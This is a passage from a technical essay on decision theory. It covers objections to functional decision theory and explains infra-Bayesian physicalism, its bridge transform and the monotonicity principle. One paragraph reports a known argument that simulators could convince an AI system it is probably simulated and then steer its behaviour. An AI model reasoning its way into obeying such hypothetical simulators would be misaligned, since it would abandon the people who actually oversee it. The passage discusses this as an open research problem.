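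He then applies this to a predictor who simulates the chooser. On one reading of its symbols, the simulation runs the chooser's algorithm, and FDT recommends taking one box. On another reading, it runs a different algorithm, the match between choice and prediction is only a correlation, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. He regards the choice of reading as arbitrary, so he concludes that FDT has no definite answer.

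The weak step is the inference from "a different algorithm" to "a mere correlation". Even if the foreign calculator does add and then reverse the sign, its output still depends on the sum, since it would have shown −7337 if the sum had been 7337. A reader made this point in a comment on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022), a reply to FDT's critics, noting that the foreign calculator uses the ordinary one's function as a subfunction. Someone else asked why one couldn't equally say that the ordinary calculator depends on the foreign one. The answer was that direction doesn't matter, because dependence only means that the two outputs vary together across the relevant possible worlds. This defends the claim that the foreign calculator depends on the ordinary one, but it also makes subjunctive dependence look a lot like correlation.

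In Newcomb's problem, suppose the simulation ends by lighting a lamp or leaving it dark, and the predictor's assistant fills the opaque box if the lamp is lit. The chooser needs to know whether the lamp lights if F outputs "one box". Calling the lit lamp "not two boxes" instead of "one box" makes no difference. A commenter under MacAskill's essay likewise called the calculators isomorphic and compared them to a chooser who says "two-box" while her simulation says "deux boîtes".

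MacAskill expected the same problem to arise for any account of how one process can depend on another that runs a different algorithm. His calculator example doesn't show this, because the two displays are related in the same way however one interprets them.

### The isomorphic economy

MacAskill has a stronger argument against FDT. Since most accounts of computation let one system run many algorithms at once, some part of the US economy might happen to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm, F. If so, when she supposes that F has a different output, she also has to suppose a different economy. If national income is $1 billion higher on some mapping when F outputs "two boxes", an FDT agent who cares about national income would take two boxes, at an expected loss of $979,000 to herself. She would do so because of a coincidence that MacAskill considers clearly irrelevant to the agent's choice.

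How serious this problem is depends on how closely the process matches F. Someone could pair last year's prices with the steps of F after the fact, as Putnam did with the rock. If F had a different output, that person would have to change the pairing, but the prices could stay the same, so there is no reason to draw an arrow from F to the prices. Agreement on a single yes-or-no decision also easily happens by chance, since about half of all unrelated yes-or-no events will match it. A process that answered at random would agree with F on 100 yes-or-no problems about once in 10³⁰ tries.

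If part of the economy did pass such a test, it would be like the aliens' calculator, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as depending on the sum. Emmy could then learn what she was about to decide by looking up the price of copper. Considering that price when choosing would be odd, but the price would no longer be clearly irrelevant.

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, agreed that a satisfactory account should not imply that very many processes run very many algorithms at once. He called this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

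### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also argues that FDT makes the rational choice depend on arbitrarily small physical differences. He imagines a physical condition S, similar to the smoking lesion, that makes people tend to take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. Here FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose S affects the money only through another agent, who examines S and fills the box if S will make the chooser take one box. MacAskill presumes that an FDT supporter will now want to take one box, because the agent is making a prediction. But the agent might understand only part of what it is doing, or none of it, so FDT's recommendation has to change at some level of understanding.

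Several commenters denied that the other agent makes any difference. They argued that if it looks only at S, and S is a cause of the decision, then setting F changes neither S nor the money, so the chooser should take both boxes. They gave the same answer about a predictor who relies on Scots tending to take one box and the English two. MacAskill thinks this answer removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

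Demski thought that even nationality might involve some dependence. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it helps explain why they and the chooser take two boxes. If she imagines her reasoning coming out differently, she should perhaps imagine theirs doing so too. Suppose the predictor fills the box for Scots only if most Scots take one box. If 55% of Scots take two boxes, FDT recommends one box, because a switch by that 10% would mean that most Scots take one. If 70% take two boxes, FDT recommends two, because most Scots would still take two after the switch. The graph therefore has to show which Scots reason as the chooser does.

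In another version of the argument, S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it works like a predictor. Demski and another commenter replied that every expected-utility theory sometimes switches suddenly from one choice to another. Nobody finds it strange, for example, that a traveller switches hotels at some point as the price of one slowly rises past the price of the other.

The comparison works if dependence comes in degrees. Let x be the amount by which setting F to "one box" rather than "two boxes" raises the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then better by

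$1,000,000 · x − $1,000,

so the recommendation changes at x = 0.001, where the two acts are equally good and a mistake costs nothing. But if a process either depends on F or doesn't, x might go from zero to 0.98 at a single step in the series. The advantage of one-boxing would jump from −$1,000 to $979,000 because of a negligible physical change. Hotel prices don't do that.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, so they seem to think dependence comes in degrees. They don't say how to measure those degrees.

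### Could the arrows be subjective?

Demski replied more broadly that a Bayesian already treats the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, and that logical counterfactuals (claims about what would happen if a function had a different output) might be subjective too. Two FDT agents could then disagree about the arrow to agent 2 without either being wrong about the physics. He conceded that less indeterminacy is still better.

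He also said he was happy for FDT to depend on a fact about which computations are occurring, because he thought he needed such a fact anyway to deal with anthropics and to say whether an organism is suffering.

These two replies are hard to reconcile. If there is such a fact, q is Emmy's ordinary credence in it, but someone still has to say what the fact consists in. If there isn't, q can't be her credence that the arrow exists. She could still ask how likely agent 2 is to press, supposing that F outputs "press", but she would need some basis for her answer, and the obvious one is what she could infer about agent 2 from learning F's output.

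### Twins in two languages

A reader took this approach in June 2026, in the discussion of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a blog essay that restates and extends MacAskill's case. The essay originally counted one academic decision theorist who accepts FDT, Ben Levinstein, who co-wrote a paper on the theory with Soares. A later correction reduced the count to zero because Levinstein doesn't accept the theory.

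The reader argued that MacAskill's calculators do run the same algorithm in the sense that matters, because knowing what one shows helps you work out what the other shows. One might object that everyone already knows what a calculator will show. The reader granted that this test is useful only when a program is hard enough to run that a shortcut is worth having. But an agent who is still deciding doesn't know her own output, so the test is always useful when she applies it to her own instances.

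The reader's example was a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Emmy sits in a red room, and her program is written in a language called C. Her twin sits in a blue room, and his program is written in c, which is the same language except that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, each twin gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

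Emmy first supposes that her program outputs "cooperate". Some sequence of computing steps then leads from her situation to that output. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the sequence, every step is still legal, so the same decision procedure also cooperates in a blue room when the twin is in a red one. Her twin therefore cooperates too, and she gets $1 million. By the same reasoning, if her program outputs "defect", her twin also defects and she gets $1,000. So she cooperates.

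She used only the facts that the procedure treats the colours alike and that the translation preserves behaviour, so she never had to decide whether the two programs are "really" the same algorithm. If the procedure contained the rule "cooperate only in red rooms", swapping the colours would turn a legal step into an illegal one, and the proof would rightly fail.

The example answers the objection about notation, but it assumes that Emmy knows which language her twin's program is written in and which button each output presses. If she had only a table of particle positions, she would have to discover both.

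### Does inference turn FDT into EDT?

The 2026 essay argues that FDT can't rely on inference alone, because that would turn it into an updateless form of EDT. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box unless the chooser has a gene that makes people likely to take two boxes. Learning that her algorithm outputs "one box" would be evidence that she lacks the gene and that the box is full. An agent who relies on everything she can infer from F's output therefore takes one box. But FDT is supposed to recommend taking two, for the same reason it recommends smoking in the lesion problem.

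The essay considers a repair in which the agent draws inferences only about the outputs of other algorithms, so she can no longer infer anything directly about a lesion. Its counterexample adds an algorithm that checks whether the agent has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. This algorithm's output is correlated with hers, so the repaired theory implies that she should not smoke.

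The twin case suggests a better repair, which is for FDT to admit deductions and exclude statistical evidence. Emmy deduced her twin's choice from her own output and some facts about the programs, without using statistics. In the gene case, she cannot deduce anything about her genes from "F outputs 'one box'", because the facts linking them are only statistical. With this repair, FDT would still count the twin as running Emmy's function, but not the gene or the algorithm that checks for the lesion.

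But most predictors are imperfect. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent can reason that the predictor's model of her is accurate with probability 0.99, and that an accurate model gives the same output as F. She therefore takes one box. She takes two if the predictor instead relies on an equally accurate gene, just as a CDT agent treats Neal's two kinds of predictor differently. So she has to find out which method the predictor used, and know what would count as a model of her. One of the essay's objections is that FDT's advice can depend on which of two perfectly correlated methods a predictor used.

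Proofs are also unavailable for a brother, or anyone else who reasons somewhat like the agent. The essay calls for a measure of similarity between algorithms, but nobody in the exchange supplied one. The measure would have to ignore irrelevant traits, such as whether two people make similar jokes, and it couldn't just be the correlation between their decisions.

Demski's comments from 2019 suggest why this is difficult. He considered logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, to be significant progress. But so far it had yielded only a conditional that is closer in spirit to EDT and behaves like FDT in some problems but not in general.

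The essay also describes a paradox in which someone is psychologically identical to you until the two of you play a prisoner's dilemma, and then defects. You should defect too, but then the two of you ran the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. If you had cooperated, you would have run different algorithms, so you should have defected. The paradox depends on judging whether two processes run the same algorithm by whether their outputs match on this one occasion, the same test that caused trouble with the jammed button. A calculator struck by a cosmic ray may show the wrong sum even though it was built to add. If your double defected because of a similar fault, the two of you can still run the same function, and you should cooperate if such faults are rare.

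### Supposing that a function has another output

In the proof about the twins, Emmy supposed first that her program cooperates and then that it defects. One of these suppositions is mathematically false, because a deterministic program has only one output for a given input. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considered this a serious gap in FDT. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He later published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

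He notes that mathematicians do suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime, but they then accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT worked this way, supposing that it recommends two boxes would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. Emmy's proof has the same weakness. If her program will in fact cooperate, a long enough argument from "it defects" would also prove that her twin cooperates and she gets $1,001,000. She has to stop before she finds that argument, so the theory would need a rule for when to stop.

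Schwarz adds that the revised probabilities would no longer be proper probabilities, because the agent would be certain of the supposition and presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the general worry that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. This shows that people can do something like this kind of reasoning, but it doesn't provide a rule for it.

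Suppose FDT actually outputs B in one problem and B′ in a different one. He also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT outputs A in the first problem may hold its output in the second fixed. In the twin case, Emmy sees red and her twin sees blue, so the formula puts them at different nodes, F(red) and F(blue). If she holds F(blue) fixed, her twin's choice doesn't change with hers, and she gains $1,000 by defecting. If she lets F(blue) change with F(red), she cooperates. The formula doesn't determine whether she should hold F(blue) fixed, so the graph has to include a link between the two nodes.

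In Schwarz's own case, Procreation, an agent is sure that having children would make her life miserable, but she has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might not exist. Suppose existing is worth 100 to her, the misery would cost 10, and her father's choice follows F with probability q. Under FDT, she should then have children if q is above 10%. Schwarz presents this as a case in which FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents. The agent also has to judge whether her father's deliberation decades ago ran the same function as her own.

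He wonders why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses A in this problem. That is an ordinary possibility, so supposing it doesn't require false mathematics, but it would give different arrows. The prediction would change, because a predictor who examined her would have seen a different person. The choice of an alien who independently arrived at the same decision procedure would not change, even though it depends on F in the same way as the alien calculator's display depends on the sum.

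### Are causal graphs any better?

Defenders of FDT often reply that CDT needs a graph too. In the 2026 discussion, one reader argued that Pearl's definitions of cause and intervention are ultimately circular. Another considered David Lewis's approach, which uses the closest possible world where the agent acts differently, and asked whether there is a fact about which world is closest. Demski made a similar comparison in 2019, when he suggested that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might more easily infer that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers and don't affect each other.

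Demski also argued that physical counterfactuals must ultimately be mathematical ones, because physics is mathematics. Demski withdrew this argument after a commenter replied that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still define what happens if its state suddenly changes, without supposing any false mathematics. Schwarz similarly denies that CDT involves impossible suppositions. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we also imagine that her decision function outputs "one box".

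Both theories need a graph, but causal arrows are easier to test. To find out whether Emmy's button controls a lamp, an experimenter can press it at random times and watch the lamp. F can't be tested this way, because nobody can make it give a different output for the same input.

But an experimenter can vary the input by giving Emmy and agent 2 the same randomly chosen yes-or-no problems. A gene or a lesion doesn't change with the problems, so it couldn't make the two agree on every one. If 20 problems divide evenly between yes and no, the probability that they agree on all of them by chance is about one in a million. Such agreement would be good evidence for an arrow from F to agent 2, and it would distinguish a predictor who models Emmy from one who reads her genes.

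The test works only on a machine that someone can question, so it can't be applied to a predictor who is long dead or an agent in a world that may not be actual. Agreement on 20 problems also doesn't guarantee agreement on the one about the button. The two machines may encode the same problem differently, so the experimenter needs to know which of their physical states represent the problem and which represent the answer.

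## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: inferring which computations a world runs

Emmy's decision function always gives the same output for the same input, but she can describe a different output in her beliefs and ask whether the physical world would differ between the two. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in November 2021, bases a definition on this question. A world runs a program if the world would look different depending on what the program outputs. The agent's own source code is one of the programs, so the agent can use the definition to look for itself.

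Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent to be able to state hypotheses about the world without mentioning its own senses. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel goes black. An agent like AIXI can add an exception to its physics, such as "when all the pixels are black, the fine-structure constant changes", without making its hypothesis much longer, because the condition is short to state in terms of its inputs. The same condition takes a very long description in terms of particles, since cameras have no special place in physics. An agent that states its hypotheses in physical terms will therefore give the exception almost no credence.

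Paul Christiano pointed out a stranger consequence, which Kosoy described to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws could simulate an AI system and write the results somewhere easy to describe, such as in the spins of certain electrons. If the bridge to those spins is 100 bits shorter than the bridge to a camera on Earth, and the two hypotheses are otherwise equally long, the system will consider itself about 10³⁰ times as likely to be in the simulation as on Earth. The simulators can then steer the system by choosing what it expects to see next. Kosoy and Appel think a physicalist agent could still take such a simulation seriously but would not find it overwhelmingly likely.

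### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, the underlying theory of belief, is meant for agents too small to model their whole world. A Bayesian agent is generally guaranteed to perform well only if its prior covers the true world. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule the agent has considered, while the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern it has not. The agent's false beliefs about the odd bits can prevent it from ever learning the rule for the even ones.

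An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of just one. For example, the set can fix the probabilities for the even bits of a sequence and leave the odd bits completely open, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The agent picks the act whose lowest expected value across the distributions in the set is highest.

In One Button Per World, for example, suppose the agents in both worlds choose as Emmy does, and let p be the prior probability of world 2. Pressing then has an expected value of 1 − 51p. If Emmy thinks only that p is between 0.5% and 3%, the worst case is p = 3%, where pressing is worth 1 − 1.53 = −0.53, so she doesn't press. A Bayesian who used the midpoint, 1.75%, would value pressing at about +0.11 and press. Averaging over the range gives up the guarantee that the agent's expected value will be at least the worst-case figure as long as the true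 probability is in the range.

The theory also allows distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1, which Kosoy and Appel call contributions. This lets the agent discard part of a distribution without rescaling the rest. If a contribution belongs to the agent's set, so does every contribution that gives no outcome a higher probability, including the one that gives every outcome 0.

### The bridge transform

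Each hypothesis links two sets, Γ (gamma) and Φ (phi). Γ contains all the ways of assigning outputs to programs. With a single program that outputs one bit, Γ has two members, 0 and 1, and with three such programs it has eight. Only one member is mathematically correct, but the agent doesn't know which. Φ contains the possible physical states, or whole histories, of the world. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe quantum fields and another billiard balls.

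A hypothesis Θ (theta) is a set of contributions over pairs (y, x), where y is in Γ and x is in Φ, so it is a joint belief about mathematics and physics. For instance, if Emmy runs a program on her laptop, she may not know the output or what the screen will show, but she believes the two will match.

The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, a subset α of Γ containing the assignments of outputs that the physical state leaves open. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the world runs that program. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. If α includes one assignment where the answer is 16 and another where it is 42, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer. Nobody can have typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

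The transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of contributions over triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ belongs to it if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗ θ is a member of Θ.

The second condition applies three operations, from right to left. First, (s × id)∗ moves the weight of each triple (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x), which changes only the programs' outputs. Then χ deletes the weight of any triple whose new first item is not in α. Finally, pr drops α from the remaining triples and adds up the weights of those with the same first item and x. The result must be a contribution that the original hypothesis already allowed. This means that swapping the programs' outputs for any others that the physical state leaves open does not contradict the hypothesis.

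### One program with a one-bit output

Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, and Emmy is completely uncertain which. In the copying world, the physical state is that of a lamp, which is off (0) if the output is 0 and on (1) if the output is 1. The hypothesis therefore allows only the (output, state) pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the constant world, there is only one physical state, c, and the hypothesis allows both (0, c) and (1, c).

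The program cannot fail to run in the copying world. If it did, the lamp's state would be compatible with both outputs, and the transform would contain the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0). Let s be the function that turns every output into 1. Applying s changes the triple to (1, {0, 1}, 0), which survives the deletion because 1 is in {0, 1}. Dropping α leaves (1, 0), an output of 1 with the lamp off. The hypothesis forbids this, so the original triple is not in the transform.

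The triple (0, {0}, 0) passes. Changing its output to 1 gives (1, {0}, 0), which the second operation deletes because 1 is not in {0}. This leaves only the empty contribution, which every hypothesis contains. The same reasoning applies when the output is 1, so the copying world must run the program.

In the constant world, changing the output in (0, {0, 1}, c) gives (1, c), which the hypothesis allows. The triple therefore passes, and this world need not run the program. But (0, {0}, c), in which the program does run, passes too. The transform can therefore never rule out that a world runs a program, though it can sometimes guarantee that it does.

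Most cases fall between the two. Kosoy and Appel prove that, with one such program, the greatest probability that the world doesn't run it is

1 − d,

where d is the total variation distance between the physical states' distribution if the output is 0 and their distribution if it is 1. To calculate d, add up the absolute differences in each state's probability and halve the total. If the lamp matches the output 90% of the time whichever output is correct, d is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, so the world runs the program with probability at least 80%.

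This equals Δ for the machine that matched Emmy's choice 90% of the time. With two outputs and two physical states, d is always the absolute value of Δ. It is 0 for a tossed coin and 1 for the contrarian machine, so Emmy can count the contrarian machine without relabelling its acts.

The example also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. A program can count as not running only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its output. Suppose Emmy is certain that the output is 0. The hypothesis for the constant world then allows only (0, c), so (0, {0, 1}, c) fails the test and the program counts as running, although the physical state is the same as before. In a comment, Kosoy gave the example of asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, where the answer is always yes.

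### Rocks and other candidates

Putnam's rock goes through its four states because of sunlight and gravity. Under an ordinary hypothesis about the rock, those states have the same probabilities whether Emmy's program outputs "press" or "don't press", so d is zero. Labeling p₁ as "press" doesn't change this, because the definition refers only to how the physical state varies with the output.

The theory allows a contrived mapping to be restated as a contrived hypothesis, on which the rock would have been slightly warmer at noon if Emmy's program had output "press". Kosoy told Filan that the prior should start with every kind of link between programs and physics, and that evidence then narrows them down. A simplicity prior gives the warm-rock hypothesis very little weight, because the hypothesis has to specify the link on top of the ordinary physics of rocks. The theory therefore excludes the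 rock partly by its definition and partly by Occam's razor. As with the constant world, the agent still can't be sure that the rock isn't running her program.

The definition handles ambiguous notation well. MacAskill's foreign calculator shows a different result for each possible sum, so a world that contains it runs the addition, whatever the minus sign means. If Emmy doesn't know whether a lamp copies a bit or inverts it, she has two hypotheses, and the world runs the program under both. She has to apply the transform to each hypothesis before she averages them, which is the order Kosoy and Appel use to define the transform of a prior. If she averaged first, the lamp would have the same probability of being on for either output, and the program would no longer have to be running.

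The definition of running a program is also very broad. Merge sort and insertion sort give the same output, so if the hypothesis includes this fact, a world that runs one also runs the other. A newspaper that prints Emmy's decision counts as running her program, and so does a statistical predictor whose prediction varies with the program's output. Even a lesion would count if the hypothesis made its presence vary with that output. This definition is therefore also open to Oesterheld's objection to output matching, which is that two processes can produce the same results but differ in their experiences.

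### How the agent finds itself

An agent can get its own source code, G, by quining, as in cousin_it's version of UDT. For a history h of past actions and observations, G(h) is the program that computes the agent's next action. If a world runs G(h), the agent exists there and has observed h.

Kosoy explained this to Filan using the example of a red room. Suppose Emmy wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that she will see one, without having to find her eyes or hands in the physical description. She considers two things her program might do on seeing a red room, raise her left hand or raise her right. If the world the hypothesis describes would differ between the two cases, that world runs her program with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that she will see red.

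This gives Emmy a substitute for P(o | w), the probability of her observation in a given world, but in this theory she doesn't use it to rule worlds out. As in UDT, she chooses a whole policy in advance. Worlds that don't run her program under any circumstances have little influence on her choice, because they turn out the same whatever she does.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism does not count copies of a computation separately, so 80 machines running G(h) make no more difference than one. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking when two servers become a single machine that calculates every byte twice, a puzzle much like Christiano's splitting computer. Sleeping Beauty's two identical awakenings after tails therefore count as one computation, and the second gives tails no extra weight.

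### Preferences about computations

UDT still needed a bridge from physics to whatever the agent values. Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids the need for one by having the agent care only about computations. Its loss function L(y, α) depends on the programs' outputs and on which facts about them the physical state fixes, but not on the physical state itself.

A selfish agent cares about which inputs its own code receives. For other preferences, someone has to specify which programs matter. Suppose an agent wants gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. Kosoy and Appel have it consider the programs that compute a cell's state from the earlier cells that determine it. The agent treats a stretch of the grid's history as real if the world runs those programs for every cell in it, and then counts the gliders there. They suggest handling a preference for diamonds the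 same way, with a theory of physics in place of the rules of Life, but they did not know how to extend the method to a theory that involves chance.

On this view, a simulated diamond is as good as any other. Filan asked about a quantum universe that simulates a classical world and a classical universe that simulates a quantum world. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss function can't really distinguish them. Someone who wants a diamond made of carbon, not just the computation that describes one, can't express this preference in the theory.

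### Evaluating a choice

To evaluate a policy π, the agent takes the weighted average of the bridge transforms of all its hypotheses, dropping the physical states. It keeps the contributions that give weight only to pairs (y, α) consistent with following π. The policy's loss is then

max Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α),

where the sum runs over all pairs (y, α) and the maximum is over the remaining contributions θ. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest loss.

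In One Button Per Agent, suppose the units of utility are programs that Emmy wants the world to run. Agent 1's button starts one program, and agent 2's button stops 50 others. On hypothesis H, both buttons depend on G. On hypothesis H′, only agent 1's button depends on G, and agent 2 does not press its button. If H has prior weight q, not pressing has a loss of 1 and pressing has a loss of 50q, so Emmy presses if q is below 2%. FDT gave the same threshold when q was the probability of an arrow from her decision function to agent 2's button.

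Kosoy and Appel tentatively define "consistent with π" to require that G(h) match π only if the world has also run G on every earlier part of h, and the actions recorded in h are the ones G output. If G had to match π on every input, Emmy would also be responsible for what she does in simulations that start with false memories. She could then never rely on her memory, and so could never learn anything.

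### The monotonicity principle

Because the transform can never guarantee that a program isn't running, the agent can't act on a preference that a program not run. Suppose Emmy counts a simulation of someone suffering as a loss of 100, and she can pay 1 unit to switch off a machine that is running one. If she keeps her money, her loss is 100. If she pays, the machine stops, but the same simulation may still be running somewhere she doesn't know about, so her worst-case loss is 101. She therefore doesn't pay.

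Kosoy and Appel call the resulting constraint the monotonicity principle: if the world runs more programs, an agent's loss must not increase. They prove that an agent with any other loss function will evaluate policies as if it had one that obeys the principle. Suppose an agent can see only a red room or a green room and cares only about these experiences. It must rank seeing neither room as worst and having both experiences as best, with red alone and green alone in between. In general, a selfish agent must regard death as the worst possible outcome, and no agent can regard the creation of an extra, causally separate world as bad.

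The constraint arises because Kosoy and Appel wanted a more detailed description of a world to narrow down the possibilities and never add any. A description in terms of tennis balls may leave out computations that a description in terms of atoms would reveal, and a still finer description might reveal more. The transform therefore has to allow from the start for programs that only a finer description would show.

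They list four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible. Humans may not be physicalist agents, since evolution had no reason to make them so. The formalism may be wrong. An agent may always give some probability to surviving its apparent death, in which case a preference for death over a terrible life reflects a belief about the afterlife. Finally, one could accept the principle and its odd consequences. They also argue that an AI system that followed the principle on a user's behalf would usually do nearly what the user wanted. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something worse, but they think something else must already have gone badly wrong by then. About a year later, Kosoy still called the principle the strongest objection to the theory.

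David Matolcsi's 2023 essay, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, argues that the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism itself. He imagines an agent that can create a person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. Matolcsi assumes that torturing each further perfect copy of someone adds less badness than torturing the one before. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of copies of this torture and none of the ice cream. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies and there are already 10¹² of them, one more adds about 0.0000005 times as much as the first would have. The ice cream counts in full, so the agent accepts the trade.

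Any theory that adds up value has trouble with a universe that may contain every possible event many times over. But Matolcsi points out that an ordinary agent has no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams, so it would still refuse. A reply under the essay, evidently by Kosoy, objects that the conclusion follows only if the agent allows that anything might be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes this assumption, but infra-Bayesianism in general does not. The objection therefore correctly limits the argument to the physicalist version, but doesn't defend that version against it.

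### A transform that can rule programs out

Ogren presents a revised transform that removes the monotonicity principle, and credits Kosoy with all the mathematics. The conservative bridge transform starts from the contributions in Br(Θ), keeps those in which the world runs as few computations as the hypothesis permits, and then adds what is needed to keep mathematics and physics consistent. The program still has to run in the copying world, but in the constant world only the triples with α = {0, 1} remain, so it definitely doesn't run. Emmy can now reduce her loss from 100 to 1 by switching off the machine, if nothing else in her hypothesis depends on the simulation.

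Ogren shows a drawback of the revision with an example much like the constant world. Suppose Emmy doesn't know the program's output at first, and concludes from the conservative transform that the world doesn't run it. She then becomes certain that the output is 0. Her hypothesis shrinks to (0, c), only the triple (0, {0}, c) passes, and the program now counts as running. Ruling out a mathematical possibility has therefore added a possibility about what the world runs, even though the world's physical state hasn't changed.

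Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021. They called it cheap and expected it to interfere with learning, because it breaks the property that more information only narrows things down. The writer of the reply to Matolcsi still conjectured that this property matters for learning, but granted that nobody knew whether it was necessary.

The example also raises the question of whether there is an objective fact about which programs a world runs. On both versions of the transform, if a hypothesis contains a mathematical fact, that fact counts as physically present. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this may be less subjective than it looks. An agent that has learned the fact is part of the world, so its memory depends on the fact, and another agent who knows this should agree that the fact is present. This argument works for facts an agent has recorded, but it doesn't apply to the constant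 world, which has no room for a memory.

### What the theory needs as input

The bridge transform can find running programs only if Emmy's hypothesis includes how the physical world depends on their outputs. If her hypothesis is a fixed table of particle positions that doesn't vary with any program's output, she has the constant world again on a larger scale, and the transform doesn't require anything to be running. She might instead believe that each physical state is the output of a program T applied to the previous state, and that T's outputs for certain states vary with G's. Kosoy and Appel describe an agent that influences the world entirely through such links between G and T. The bridge is then a belief about mathematics, much like the P(z = a | w) that LZEDT needs.

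Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform has a precise definition and proven properties, whereas LZEDT leaves open how an agent should represent its uncertainty about a calculation. They show that a selfish agent with clean input and output channels, which Alexei has, evaluates policies as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent would. The proof assumes that nobody simulates the agent in situations that don't occur. If a predictor does, a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated experiences as its own.

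Nearly all the proofs concern finite sets, and none shows that an agent can learn the right links. In 2022 Kosoy expected to prove that an agent does almost as well as if it had known from the start which world it was in, provided it can tell the worlds apart by experiment without giving up much. In 2025 Ogren still called the lack of such results the theory's biggest hole. Kosoy also told Filan of a conjecture that physicalist agents in the same universe will come to agree, because none of them treats its own viewpoint as special.

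Neither result would settle One Button Per Agent. The learning result requires an experiment that distinguishes H from H′, and Emmy has none because she can't see into agent 2's room or question whoever is there. She has to rely on her prior, and Kosoy and Appel wrote that they had not yet defined a natural simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses.
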